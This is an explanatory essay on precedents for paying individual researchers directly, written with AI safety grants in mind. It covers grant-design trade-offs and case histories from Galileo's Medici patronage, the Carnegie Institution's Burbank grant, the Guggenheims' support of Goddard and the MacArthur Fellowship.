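# Funding Individuals Without an Institution: Precedents for AI Safety Grants

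## The basic ideas behind funding a person

An individual grant is money that a funder pays to a named person, rather than to their employer, for their own work or living costs. Scholarships, artists' fellowships and disaster relief all work this way. So do some grants for research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders in that field sometimes pay a researcher directly, within weeks of an application, even if the researcher is unaffiliated, meaning that no employer or university pays for, hosts or vouches for the work. Five older or parallel schemes have funded people in similar ways: private patronage of scientists, the MacArthur Fellowship, the Thiel Fellowship, Emergent Ventures and Fast Grants. They differ widely in how they choose people.

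### Why most money goes to organisations

Paying a person directly is unusual in philanthropy. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) divides American donations in 2025 among nine kinds of recipient organisation, of which religion ($151.58 billion), human services ($99.50 billion) and education ($92.01 billion) received the most. A small extra category covers giving to individuals, but most of it is medicine that drug companies' foundations give to patients. The Gates Foundation does not make direct grants to individuals except in rare circumstances and through certain programmes (*Our funding*).

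Tax law and the workload both discourage foundations from funding individuals. American private foundations risk tax penalties if they pay the wrong recipient, and Riker Danzig's *Focus on Foundations* (2016), a law firm's briefing, describes giving only to public charities as the safest course. GrantCraft's *Grants to Individuals* (2008), a practical guide for foundation staff, describes how the Foundation for the Mid South, in Mississippi, helped set up a fund for people hit by Hurricane Katrina. The foundation received more than 30,000 applications and had three people to read them. It had to borrow readers from a law school, which made the process far more work than writing one cheque to a relief charity.

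There is also an old argument that small personal grants are a bad way to support research. American foundations mostly backed university departments before the 1930s, but the Depression pushed the Rockefeller Foundation towards modest grants for individual investigators. Alan Gregg, one of its officers, objected in a 1937 memorandum that the foundation was setting up "a huge dispensary of chicken feed" (quoted in Azoulay and Li, *Scientific Grant Funding*, 2022). He also complained that short grants made a mockery of long-term planning. People who live on successive twelve-month grants face the same problem.

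An organisation also does much of the funder's checking. A university has interviewed the researcher, keeps accounts, employs a head of department who may notice if the work stops, and stakes some of its reputation on the result. Without a university, nobody vets, supervises or vouches for the work unless the funder does. American charities file a standard tax return, the Form 990, which a funder can read. Individuals have no equivalent, so the funder has to confirm identities, check credentials and ring referees. One grantmaker told GrantCraft that scams were "legion in this field". After payment, individuals send in their paperwork less reliably than charities do, and one arts funder holds back part of the grant until the final report arrives.

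Institutions have their own interests, though. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical research, found that medical schools often pushed junior scientists out of the laboratory into the clinic, where they earned the school more money. HHMI responded with an award that required recipients to spend 70% of their time on research. A funder that pays only institutions will also miss anyone whom no institution has hired.

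### The four parts of a scheme

Azoulay and Li break the design of a grant programme into four choices: who may apply, how to pick winners, what incentives to give them and how to evaluate the outcome. A funder making grants to people must therefore decide how to find candidates, who will choose among them, what conditions to attach to the money and how to judge the results.

Funders find candidates through an open call or through nominators, who are asked to propose candidates and cannot apply themselves. An open call brings in many people the funder doesn't know. One arts funder told GrantCraft that everyone thought it was "nuts" to accept open submissions, but credited them with its most exciting artists. Nominators keep the number of candidates small and are good at finding established people. But they miss anyone they haven't heard of, and unaffiliated people are the most likely to be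 missed.

A panel can make the funding decision, or one person can make it without anyone else having a veto. Panels differ a lot in how they combine opinions. Azoulay and Li argue that averaging scores may favour conventional applications, because an original one is more likely to attract a bad review. Venture capital firms often avoid this problem with young companies by letting any one partner champion an investment. For mature companies, where avoiding a loss matters more, they tend to use majority votes or consensus.

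Conditions matter because a grant is an advance payment for something nobody can fully specify, and the funder cannot ask for the money back just because the work failed. A prize for past achievement usually carries no conditions. At the other extreme, programme staff set milestones and stop paying if the recipient misses them. A more unusual condition comes from the Durfee Foundation in Los Angeles, which funds $35,000 sabbaticals for the heads of charities and forbids them to contact their offices while away.

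Some funders barely track results, because they do not want to burden recipients, lack the staff, or, in the case of prizes, are not legally required to collect reports. Others usually count what recipients went on to do, such as finishing projects, winning tenure and raising more money. Azoulay and Li imagine a scientist who, two years after a grant, has trained three graduate students and published ten more articles, an impressive record that she might have achieved without the grant.

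### What the money changed

The counterfactual is what the recipient would have done without the grant. Suppose a programmer uses a six-month grant to write software that she would otherwise have finished at weekends over two years. The grant let her finish the software eighteen months sooner.

HHMI used to give medical students partial scholarships, on the theory that debt was driving them out of research and into private practice. Its staff later found that the physician-scientists in its programmes had generally wanted that career from the start, and that debt had not affected their choice. In 2005–06, according to GrantCraft, HHMI dropped the scholarships and instead funded scientists starting their first faculty jobs, because that was when people were giving up research.

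Recipients' success therefore has two sources. The selection effect is the part that comes from choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. A fund that sent one dollar to every gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad would soon have many successful alumni because of selection. The treatment effect is the part that the grant caused. If a nurse can run a study only because a grant covers her lost shifts for a year, the study is part of the treatment effect.

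Put numbers on it: 60 of a scheme's 100 recipients do something notable, and 45 of those would have done it unfunded. The selection effect is 45 and the treatment effect is 15, and no amount of staring at the list of 60 will separate them. (If the prestige of the award opened doors, that counts as treatment too, though a smaller cheque might have done the same job.)

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people chosen at an exceptional moment to do less well afterwards, regardless of the grant's effect. Suppose a funder picks a chemist after her best year, when her output was three standard deviations above the average for her peers. If the correlation between one year's output and the next is 0.5, her expected output next year is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is still excellent but visibly worse. Comparing recipients with their own best year therefore makes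 the grant look useless or even harmful, whereas the selection effect makes it look too good when recipients are compared with ordinary members of their profession.

### Counting successes and adding up value

Returns are heavy-tailed when a few grants produce most of the total value and most grants produce little. A publisher has heavy-tailed returns if one bestseller pays for forty novels that few people read. Science seems to follow the same pattern. *Alternative Models of Research Funding* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes publications, patents and impact as highly skewed across scientists.

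This means counting the grants that worked can be misleading. Suppose two schemes each spend $1 million on 50 grants of $20,000, and a grant counts as a success if it produces more value than it cost.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Large successes | 2 grants, worth $2 million each | none |
| Modest successes | 8 grants, worth $50,000 each | 35 grants, worth $40,000 each |
| Grants that produce nothing | 40 | 15 |
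| Success rate | 20% | 70% |
| Total value | $4.4 million | $1.4 million |

Scheme B has far more successes, but Scheme A produces about three times as much value, and two people account for 91% of that value. A funder who has promised the board a high success rate will gradually come to favour Scheme B without deciding to.

One round of grants is also poor evidence of whether Scheme A's judges choose well. If each grant had a 4% chance of a large success, 50 grants would produce two on average, but about 13% of the time the same judges, working in the same way, would find none. The total would then fall to around $400,000, well below Scheme B's. Scheme A's treatment effect also depends largely on whether its two most successful grantees needed the funding. If both would have succeeded without it, the effect is at most $400,000, less than half of what the scheme spent.

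Larger portfolios have more predictable results. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 independent projects, each costing $1 million and trying to cure cancer. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, nearly all of them will fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000, or about 86%. (Their text gives the odds as 0.00001 percent, which looks like a mistake, since it would make the answer about 2%.) A funder making fifty grants a year has too few projects to rely on this effect.

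### People, independence and speed

People often conflate three practices when they discuss individual grants: choosing people instead of projects, paying people outside institutions, and deciding quickly. A scheme can do any one of these without the others, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

Funding a person means judging the applicant's record and promise and leaving the choice of work largely to them. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (2019) gives two arguments for this approach. Nobody has to write or review project proposals, which cost about C$40,000 each to prepare at Canada's natural sciences and engineering council, and funders judge scientists on their merits as a whole instead of on one plan.

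The favourite evidence for funding people comes from HHMI. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators, who get five years of money and a lenient first review, with similar scientists on project grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The HHMI scientists produced very highly cited papers at a higher rate and also more duds, as one would expect if they took bigger risks. The blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true, and points out that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Even if the effect is as large as reported, the comparison can't show how much of it came from choosing people over projects, because HHMI also gave its scientists more time and more room to fail. In *Peer review for science funding*, Tartari and Kolympiris (2022) treat long horizons, lax reviews and good feedback as necessary for funding people to work.

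Judging the person also has a drawback. When reviewers at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research focused on the scientist, 13.9% of men's applications won funding, compared with 9.2% of women's. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that the two rates did not differ significantly when reviewers focused on the proposed science. Many funders consider both. The Australian Research Council, for example, gives the proposal 70% of the weight and the researchers 30%.

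Funding a person rather than a project does not require anyone to leave an institution. Germany's Max Planck Society gives its institute directors unconditional lump sums every year, which is about as close as any funder comes to funding people alone. Those directors all work inside a research organisation. A funder can also pay an unaffiliated person to carry out one narrowly defined project.

How quickly a grant is made is separate from whether it funds a person or a proposal. Two programmes at the US National Science Foundation, RAPID and EAGER, usually get money to researchers in less than a month, while a typical federal science grant spends nine to twelve months in review, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*. RAPID and EAGER are faster because they skip peer review, but they still fund proposals.

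The five precedents combine these features differently. Private patrons chose people, often with no institution behind them, and took as long as they liked to decide. The MacArthur Fellowship chooses people on their past performance, but many of its fellows hold university posts and the selection is slow. The Thiel Fellowship chooses young people and pays them to work outside university, but it isn't especially quick. Emergent Ventures comes closest to combining all three features because it responds quickly, requires no institution and bets heavily on the applicant. Fast Grants offered only speed, since under the terms in University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020) it decided in under 48 hours but funded only COVID-19 work by scientists who ran their own labs or research programmes at academic institutions.

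## Private patrons of independent scientists before 1945

A patron pays for someone's work out of a private fortune and answers to nobody for the choice. Patrons usually find scientists through acquaintance or reputation, often with a go-between to vouch for them. The patron offers a pension, or a salaried place in the household with light duties, and gets status, advice or a share in the results in return. There is no application deadline or selection panel, and the money continues for as long as the two get on. Tyler Cowen, the economist who runs Emergent Ventures, appeals to this age of patronage as a model. Galileo, Joseph Priestley, Luther Burbank and Robert Goddard all had patrons, although Burbank's was an institution that a rich man had set up to choose whom to fund.

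### Galileo and the Medici

In 1609 Galileo Galilei was a professor of mathematics at Padua, in the Venetian Republic, where he lectured and also taught private pupils who lodged in his house. He had spent summers teaching mathematics to Cosimo de' Medici, the heir to Tuscany's ruling family. Cosimo had become grand duke by January 1610, when Galileo used his telescope to discover four moons circling Jupiter. Galileo named them the Medicean Stars, dedicated the book that announced them to Cosimo, and negotiated for a post. By July he was Philosopher and Mathematician to the Grand Duke, on 1,000 scudi a year, with a chair at Pisa that required no teaching.

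The historian Mario Biagioli argues in *Galileo, Courtier* (1993) that Galileo and the Medici were mainly exchanging status. The Medici used Jupiter as an emblem of their dynasty, so Galileo offered them a family monument by naming its moons after them. In return, he wanted the title of philosopher. Universities ranked mathematicians below philosophers and expected them to calculate where the planets would appear, while philosophers explained what the heavens were really like. A court title let Galileo argue with philosophers as an equal.

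The Medici had no referees to assess Galileo's claims. He went to Tuscany that spring and showed Cosimo Jupiter's moons, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler supported him in print. Afterwards the court judged him largely by how he performed in learned disputes, such as one about why bodies float. Biagioli describes these disputes as a kind of after-dinner entertainment at which a court philosopher had to impress.

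The Medici kept paying Galileo after Cosimo died in 1621 and continued until Galileo's own death in 1642, but they couldn't protect him from conviction by the Inquisition in 1633. Biagioli reads the trial partly as the fall of a favourite, since Pope Urban VIII had admired Galileo and then dropped him. The Medici salary gave Galileo free time and a higher rank, but he had made his telescope and discovered Jupiter's moons before the appointment. The discovery won him the job, and Venice had just agreed to nearly double his pay.

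### Priestley, Shelburne and the subscribers

Joseph Priestley was a minister in Leeds who did chemistry on the side. In 1773 he went to work for the Earl of Shelburne, a politician, on the recommendation of a mutual friend, Richard Price. Revolutionary Players, a history site about the English Midlands, gives the terms as £250 a year with a house and the use of a fine library and laboratory. Officially he was the earl's librarian, but he also kept Shelburne company and travelled with him to Paris. On 1 August 1774 he heated red mercuric oxide and collected the gas now known as oxygen.

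Priestley was already a recognized scientist when Shelburne hired him. The French Academy of Sciences had admitted him in 1772, according to the archival directory SNAC's *Priestley, Joseph, 1733-1804*, and he had a medal from the Royal Society. So the selection effect is large here too. The patronage probably had some treatment effect as well, since a librarian with an undemanding employer has more free time than a minister with a large congregation.

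Shelburne seems to have judged Priestley's work by his company and reputation, and the arrangement ended for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Priestley supported the American colonists and held religious views many people found repugnant, and by the late 1770s the two men had drifted apart. Schofield, in *The Enlightened Joseph Priestley*, dates Priestley's years at Calne, near Shelburne's estate, from 1773 to 1780. The two parted on decent terms, and Shelburne kept paying Priestley an annuity of £150.

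Priestley then moved to Birmingham, where he again had a congregation. A group of friends, including the potter Josiah Wedgwood, subscribed towards the cost of his experiments. He turned down a pension to stay independent. Relying on several subscribers was safer than relying on one earl, because a quarrel with any one subscriber would cost him only part of his income.

### The Carnegie Institution's search for the exceptional man

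Andrew Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901 and became the richest man in the world. That December he announced a $10 million gift to find "the geniuses of the Republic" and set them to work. The institution it created, now called Carnegie Science, says the gift equalled Harvard's endowment and was far more than all American universities together spent on basic research. The gift was made in 5% bonds, which provided about $500,000 a year to spend.

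The trust deed appears in the Carnegie Institution of Washington's *Year Book No. 1* (1903). One of its aims was to discover "the exceptional man in every department of study", inside or outside of schools, and let him make his special work his life's work. That is about as pure a statement of funding people as one could write. It does not mention projects, and it treats a university post as irrelevant. It also gives no hint of how to recognise an exceptional man, which Carnegie left to a board made up largely of politicians, bankers and lawyers, with a few scientists. (One of the scientists, the palaeontologist Charles Walcott, had no university training himself.)

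Within two years the institution had received 1,042 applications in 33 fields. The trustees set up 18 advisory committees of specialists and commissioned a directory of American scientists, and in November 1902 they voted $200,000 for research grants in the coming year. Although the institution had been looking for exceptional men outside the schools, most of the early awards were "minor grants" of a few thousand dollars, spread among scientists who already had academic posts.

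Some of the Carnegie Institution of Washington's grantees were its own advisers. Theodore Richards, a Harvard chemist, sat on the chemistry committee and later appears as a grantee in the institution's *Year Book No. 6* (1908). George Ellery Hale sat on the astronomy committee and went on to run the institution's observatory on Mount Wilson. In all, the institution funded the dream projects of eight committee members. They may well have deserved the money; Richards later won a Nobel Prize. Still, when a funder asks a committee of experts to find exceptional people, the experts will tend to start with the committee's own members.

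The second president, Robert Woodward, took over in January 1904 and disliked the minor grants because he thought them inefficient and hard to make accountable, according to Carnegie Science. Under by-laws that the trustees adopted that December, every grant request went to Woodward, who had to report on it to the executive committee. Grantees also had jobs and lectures to give elsewhere, which made it hard to hold them to account if they did little. Alan Gregg made much the same complaint about "chicken feed" at the Rockefeller Foundation three decades later.

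Woodward replaced many small grants with fewer, longer "research associateships" for proven investigators, such as the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan. These investigators answered to Carnegie for the work, not to their universities. The number of active grants fell from 75 in 1905 to 32 by 1909. Woodward also built up permanent departments with salaried staff, and described the result as "a university in which there are no students". The 1907 Year Book lists ten departments, covering subjects from marine biology to terrestrial magnetism. Later presidents phased out external grants.

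The argument for departments was scientific as well as administrative. Merriam, then the institution's president, described them in *The Carnegie Institution of Washington* as a way for groups to work together on great questions. Some questions did need group work. Mapping the earth's magnetic field took more than 200 overland expeditions and a purpose-built ship with almost no iron in it, far more than a gifted physicist could have managed with a $3,000 grant.

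But a department is also easier to supervise, which benefits the funder but is little evidence of whether the grants were producing good science. Woodward also continued to choose people, since associateships were larger, safer bets on individuals whose ability was no longer in doubt. Andrew Carnegie was pleased with the departments and gave another $12 million between 1907 and 1911. A more rigorous test would have compared what the 75 grants of 1905 produced per dollar with what the departments did.

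### Luther Burbank's missing records

The institution did make one famous grant to a man outside the universities, Luther Burbank, a self-taught plant breeder in Santa Rosa, California, who sold new varieties to nurserymen. Janick (2015) counts more than 800 of them over his career in *Luther Burbank*, including the Shasta daisy and the potato from which the Russet Burbank descends. The Russet Burbank is now the most widely planted potato in North America.

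Burbank got the grant much as Galileo got his post. Magazine articles, including one by the president of Stanford University, had made him a celebrity, and he had a friend on the board, Judge William Morrow, who was one of Carnegie's original trustees. Comstock House History's *Burbanks Follies* (2008), an essay on a local history blog, reprints a January 1905 newspaper report that credits the award to the efforts of Morrow, who had just hosted Burbank.

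The grant was $10,000 a year, but accounts of its intended length differ. The *Brief Chronology of Luther Burbanks Life* (2023), from the museum at his old house, gives ten years, while Comstock House History quotes the wording "for so long a time as may be mutually agreeable". Sources also differ slightly on the dates. The guide to the Library of Congress' *Luther Burbank Papers* dates the stipend from 1905 to 1910, while Janick writes that the institution awarded it in 1904 and stopped it in 1909. Either way, he received it for about five years, or roughly $50,000 in all.

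This was a lot of money for the institution, equal to 5% of everything the board had voted for research grants in 1902–03. It mattered less to Burbank, whose sales had passed $16,000 a year by 1897, according to *The Training of a Human Plant* (Mead, 2022), a history thesis based on Burbank's papers. That figure is sales, not profit, but he had a business to go back to, so Carnegie had less leverage over him than it would have had over a scientist with no other income.

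The Carnegie Institution's trustees wanted to free Burbank from having to sell each new plant as soon as it was ready, and to get a scientific account of how he bred them. The institution would pay for a trained biologist to visit, watch him work and write the account. Andrew Carnegie had told the trustees that a man of science should go to Burbank "cap in hand". The first biologist gave up after a few months. The second, George Shull, a young botanist from the institution's Station for Experimental Evolution, arrived in 1906.

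Shull found very little to write up. Burbank did most of the work in his head and kept few notes, many of them in a private code. He sometimes put pollen from several species on one blossom, so nobody could tell afterwards which plant had fathered the seedlings. He once showed Shull a row of hybrid plums with green and purple leaves. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity predicted that the colours would split three to one, but only about a tenth of the leaves looked green, and Burbank took this as proof that Mendel was wrong. Shull counted them and found a ratio of almost exactly three to one. Burbank was unmoved and said, "I never count anything." During Shull's nine-day visit in October 1907, Burbank gave him two hours.

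Comstock House History calls Burbank's conduct shameful. Edward Wickson, a Berkeley professor whom Mead quotes at length, defended him at the time, and the defense has some merit. Burbank raised plants by the tens of thousands and destroyed nearly all of them; after one failed experiment he burned 65,000 hybrid berry bushes. Taking full notes on every seedling would have slowed him greatly. His skill was walking down a row and seeing which plant to keep, and he probably could not have explained it even if he had wanted to.

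Wickson made this defence in a 1905 article that also said Burbank kept no notes of his materials, processes or results. Anyone at the institution could therefore have read in a railway company's magazine, during the grant's first year, that the notes it was paying for did not exist. The institution could have learned the same before making the award by spending an afternoon with Burbank's notebooks.

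Burbank's Carnegie grant ended through a quarrel about books. In February 1907 Shull reported that an editor from the Cree Publishing Company of Minneapolis was living in Burbank's old house and going through his scrapbooks. Comstock House History's *Burbank Follies Part III* (2010) adds that the company had been negotiating with Burbank for over a year for a ten-volume set on his methods, which was roughly what Carnegie thought it was paying for. Cree's advertising also presented him as a miracle-worker. In August 1908 Woodward wrote that all this had to stop if the connection was to continue. Burbank replied that he had no interest in the Cree books or the Carnegie money, and had accepted the grant only for the good of humanity.

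Historians weigh the causes differently. The museum's chronology cites the poor records, and Janick cites Shull's finding that the methods were more art than science. Mead thinks the publishing dispute mattered most, and the letters support him, since Woodward was still prepared to carry on in August 1908, long after everyone knew about the records. But because of the missing records, few people at the institution had a reason to fight for the grant. At a meeting that year the trustees conceded that it was unlikely to produce anything of scientific worth. Carnegie still had hopes for Burbank, though he mentioned that people kept asking him why the institution was "subsidizing a faker". Comstock House History's *Burbank Follies Part IV* (2014) recounts that when the story reached the newspapers around New Year 1910, the institution was rumoured to dislike Burbank's "commercialism". Burbank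 told a reporter that he had heard nothing of the kind.

Burbank's results were real and easy to check, and sceptics checked them. When he bred a plum without a stone, Liberty Hyde Bailey of Cornell University didn't dare bite into it, and pared one down with a knife until he reached the soft kernel. But nobody could check Burbank's explanations, and some were wrong. He believed, for instance, that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Janick points out that experts also rejected some claims that turned out to be right. They denied that his plumcots were true crosses of plum and apricot, and Hugo de Vries, a leading botanist, rejected his claim that crossing two species could produce what was essentially a new one that bred true. Good records would have let Shull sort the sound claims from the unsound ones. Without them, scientists had to accept or dismiss Burbank's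 work as a whole, and they mostly dismissed it.

A funder who backs an unaffiliated person for an unusual gift can judge the results directly if they are tangible, like a new plum. If the funder wants knowledge that other people can use, the grant terms should require record-keeping from the start. Carnegie chose Burbank for his skill at breeding plants but assessed him on whether his work produced knowledge others could use. The grant seems to have changed little in either respect. Burbank had produced his potato and his daisy and earned most of his reputation before it, he kept introducing new plants during and after it, and Shull never published the account of his work.

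Shull had more success with his own work. His studies of inbreeding in maize led to hybrid corn, which transformed American farming. Carnegie had hired him straight after his doctorate and put him in a department.

### Goddard and the Guggenheims

Robert Goddard taught physics at Clark University in Massachusetts and built rockets, for which newspapers ridiculed him. The Smithsonian Institution had given him a total of $10,000 by 1927, according to NASA. In March 1926 he launched the first liquid-fueled rocket. Three years later Charles Lindbergh, famous for flying the Atlantic alone, visited him in Worcester. Lindbergh was impressed and recommended Goddard to two associates, the philanthropist Daniel Guggenheim and his son Harry, according to New Mexico History's *Goddard, Robert Hutchings*.

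The first grant, in 1930, was $50,000. Goddard and his wife Esther moved to Roswell, New Mexico, where there was space to fire rockets and there were few onlookers. The Guggenheims paid for work there from 1930 to 1932 and again from 1934 to 1942. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space* puts the total at about $188,500, while the Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, which looks after a former Guggenheim estate, says $183,500. Either figure averages between $18,000 and $19,000 for each year in Roswell.

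Goddard's patrons relied on trust and occasional visits to assess his work. On 23 September 1935, Lindbergh and Harry Guggenheim came to Roswell to see a launch, but a technical fault prevented it. According to the Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, they decided he was on the right track because earlier rockets in the series had flown, and they kept paying. A programme officer who required milestones might well have stopped the funding. None of the Guggenheims who paid for the work ever saw a Goddard rocket fly. Their support ended in 1942, when Goddard left Roswell for war work with the US Navy.

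Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence that the money made a difference, because the payments stopped and later resumed. The grant let Goddard work on rockets full time, and by December 1930 one had reached 2,000 feet, according to Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches*. When the Roswell money lapsed in 1932, he went back to teaching and flew no rockets until after it resumed. The simplest explanation is that he could not build and fly large rockets without the Guggenheims' money, though many other things changed in those years, which included the worst of the Depression.

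It is less clear whether Goddard's rockets had any influence. He worried that rivals would use his ideas, and Roswell suited him partly because it was remote. The Guggenheims did not force him to share his work. NASA Earth Observatory says that it was virtually ignored in the United States and made little impression on government officials, although he had worked out gyroscopic control, steering vanes and fuel pumps that later rockets also used. His patrons' great strength was their patience, but it also left him free to work almost alone for a decade.

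### The patrons nobody remembers

Four cases can show how patronage worked but not how often it succeeded. They are subject to survivorship bias, since the patrons people remember are mostly the ones whose scientists succeeded. Historians know about Shelburne's librarian, Joseph Priestley, because he discovered oxygen. If another earl gave £250 a year to a chemist who discovered nothing, people had little reason to write about it, and the household accounts may have been destroyed long ago.

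The distortion can be very large. Suppose 100 patrons each support one scientist, five of the scientists become famous, and historians write about those five and two others. A reader of the histories would find that patronage worked in five of seven cases (71%), when the true rate was 5%. Studying the seven in more depth would not correct the error, because the other 93 are missing from the histories.

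Whether a scientist's papers survive can also depend on luck. A mob destroyed Joseph Priestley's papers in the Birmingham riots of 1791, but his account of his life up to 1787 happened to escape (Priestley and Priestley, *Memoirs of Dr. Joseph Priestley*, 1904, preface).

The Carnegie Institution is a partial exception, because it printed the names of everyone it paid, successful or not. Its 1907 Year Book has more than fifty entries for work outside the departments, including Richards and many people whom only specialists would now recognise. Burbank is the only name under botany. A historian could follow everyone on such a list and work out a success rate, which is impossible for earls and grand dukes. The failure of the Burbank grant is also well documented because of the institution's records, whereas a private patron could have let the payments lapse and said nothing.

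Many scientists who worked without an institution had no patron and lived on family money. Charles Darwin never held a paid scientific post. His father was a rich doctor and investor, and his wife was a Wedgwood, from the pottery family that had helped pay for Priestley's experiments. Henry Cavendish, who discovered hydrogen, inherited one of the largest fortunes in England. Such careers suggest that a talented person with decades of free time can do remarkable things, but they aren't evidence that patrons can pick the right person, because no patron chose Darwin. The closest thing to a funding decision in his career came in 1831, when he asked his father to let him sail on HMS *Beagle* and to pay his expenses. His father refused, and changed his mind only after Darwin's uncle, Josiah Wedgwood's son, wrote in support.

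## The MacArthur Fellowship: secret nomination and no conditions

Andrew Carnegie wanted his trustees to find exceptional people in any field and free them to do their own work. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation has run a programme with almost the same aim since 1981. John MacArthur, who owned the largest privately held insurance company in the United States, died in 1978. That August, William Kirby showed his fellow board members at the foundation an article by George Burch in the *American Heart Journal*. Burch wanted funders to seek out creative researchers and then leave them alone, without grant applications, review committees or pressure to publish.

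MacArthur's son Roderick, who also sat on the board, proposed a programme on these lines. According to the MacArthur Foundation's question-and-answer page, *MacArthur Fellows*, the board wanted to give people enough money to live decently without other work, for long enough to set their own agenda, with no conditions. The foundation has since named almost 1,200 fellows. It did keep a reviewing committee, which Burch had complained about, but candidates never deal with it and usually don't know that it is discussing them.

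### From nomination to phone call

Throughout the year, the foundation's staff invite people to serve as confidential nominators for several months. Staff get names from board members, past nominators and other experts, and look for people whose work brings them into contact with creative people. Cecilia Conrad, who used to run the programme, writes in her essay *Are Truffles Getting Harder to Find?* that it once relied on a very small group of nominators, and that email allowed it to build a larger and more varied network. A nominator writes a statement about the quality of a candidate's work and what the award would do for the candidate, and names people who could give an independent opinion. The foundation receives about 2,000 nominations each year.

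A senior staff member judges whether each nomination is timely and plausible. For the most promising candidates, staff put together a file of letters from experts, samples of the candidate's work and any published reviews. They can often watch a talk online, but they still go to see some candidates in person. They also ask for letters from people outside the candidate's immediate field, because specialists can be biased against really new ideas.

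The file goes to a selection committee of about a dozen people from the arts, sciences, business and public service, who also serve in confidence. They may ask staff to investigate a candidate further, wait for the candidate to finish a piece of work, or drop the candidate. At the last meeting of each cycle they recommend the strongest candidates to the foundation's board, which makes the final decision. The board usually approves 20 to 30 fellows a year, or 1 to 1.5 for every hundred nominations. The programme's director phones the winners shortly before the public announcement. The whole process takes at least nine months, normally more than a year and sometimes several years.

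The committee awards fellowships as a group, and a nominator can champion a candidate in writing but has no vote. Marlies Carruth, the programme's director, describes every award in *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review* as an endorsement by the fellow's peers. That standard is hard to meet for someone whose peers think she is wrong, so the outside letters and the mixed committee matter. The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program*, which summarises a 2012–13 review, calls the evaluation process effective, but this finding is based on interviews with insiders, and nobody checked whom the process had missed.

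### Why nobody can apply

The ban on applications follows from Burch's complaint that applying for grants wastes researchers' time. Nominees spend no time on the process, and those who are bad at selling themselves are not at a disadvantage. The ban is also practical, because an open call for $800,000 with no conditions would attract far more applications than a small staff could read. The Foundation for the Mid South had this problem with its hurricane fund.

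The drawback is that a person whom no nominator knows cannot be nominated. Staff turn away unsolicited nominations, so neither she nor a friend can put her name forward. The rules do not require a university job, but having one at a large university helps because a professor meets dozens of potential nominators at seminars and conferences. An independent researcher has to become known through her publications or well-connected acquaintances.

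Nominees who fail in one cycle stay on file, and according to the review, the foundation never fully removes anyone from consideration. This makes sense when nominators serve for only a few months, because whoever proposed a candidate may not be there to propose her again. It also lets the committee postpone a decision instead of rejecting someone whose book is half written. But waiting for more evidence makes the choice safer and the money less necessary. If the committee waits until a young composer's first opera succeeds, it can be surer of her talent, but other people will also have started to offer her commissions. Waiting therefore increases the selection effect and probably reduces the treatment effect.

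### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The foundation never reveals the names of nominators, referees or committee members, even to fellows. Secrecy spares them many requests from people who want a fellowship. The foundation also finds that referees write more frankly when they know that only the staff and the committee will read their letters. Conrad adds that secrecy makes them less cautious, since a referee who backs an odd candidate risks no embarrassment if the choice turns out badly. Nominators and referees must not tell candidates that they are being considered either, so the many who are not chosen don't wait for a call.

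One drawback of secret nomination is that candidates can't correct mistakes. If a referee wrongly writes that someone else did the key experiment, the candidate will never hear of it, so staff have to catch the error.

Outsiders also cannot check for favouritism. We know that the Carnegie Institution funded eight of its own advisers only because it printed the names of its advisers and grantees. Nobody outside the MacArthur Foundation can count how many fellows are nominators' students, colleagues or friends. The long chain of approvals makes it hard for any one person to arrange a fellowship for a protégé, but it does less to correct a preference shared by most nominators for certain universities or cities.

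Even among insiders interviewed for the 2012–13 review, a notable proportion, including board members, thought the selection process lacked transparency. In The Washington Post's *5 myths* (2013), Conrad replied to the charge of secrecy by pointing out that the foundation describes the process on its website. The website describes the steps but not the people who carry them out.

### $800,000 and no reports

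Fellows receive $800,000 over five years, in quarterly instalments of $40,000. *The MacArthur Foundation's 'genius' fellows* (Pollard, 2026) gives the same total. The foundation announced its newest class of 20 in September 2026. In the mid-1990s the award ranged from $150,000 to $375,000 plus health insurance, according to Durso's *As MacArthur Fellowship Turns 15, Recipients Reflect On Its Impact*. It later settled at $500,000, and the foundation raised it to $625,000 in 2013 and, according to Fortune (2023), to $800,000 in 2022.

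Fellows must be citizens or residents of the United States and cannot hold elective or senior government office. There are no other conditions. The foundation does not expect any particular product, ask how fellows spend the money or assess their work during the five-year fellowship. It knows from anecdotes that fellows have used the money for research that nobody else would fund, time off from teaching, dancers' salaries, childcare and retirement savings. The artist Iñigo Manglano-Ovalle told Chicago magazine that he spent some of his on remodelling a bedroom and bathroom, which an adoption agency required before his son could come home. The ragtime pianist Reginald Robinson bought a house and lived on the rest of the money while he made two albums.

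A funder that wanted reports might object to a fellow spending grant money on a bathroom. The foundation argues that such spending can free a person to work, which is plausible for a new father or a pianist with no salary. The lack of conditions also avoids the trouble Carnegie had with Luther Burbank, who was paid partly for a scientific record that he never supplied. But because MacArthur fellows don't have to supply any record, the foundation learns very little about which fellowships succeeded.

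### How many fellows had no institution

There is no official count of fellows by institution. The foundation publishes a spreadsheet of fellows, but Site Selection (2024), a business magazine, found it hard to sort because it has no column for institutions and many fellows list their academic department first. The magazine's scan put Harvard, Caltech, Princeton and Stanford among the most common institutions. A. J. Kaba studied all 1,014 fellows named up to 2018 and found that doctorates made up 56% of their highest degrees, according to the abstract in New Savanna's *MacArthur Fellows, 1981-2018* (2024).

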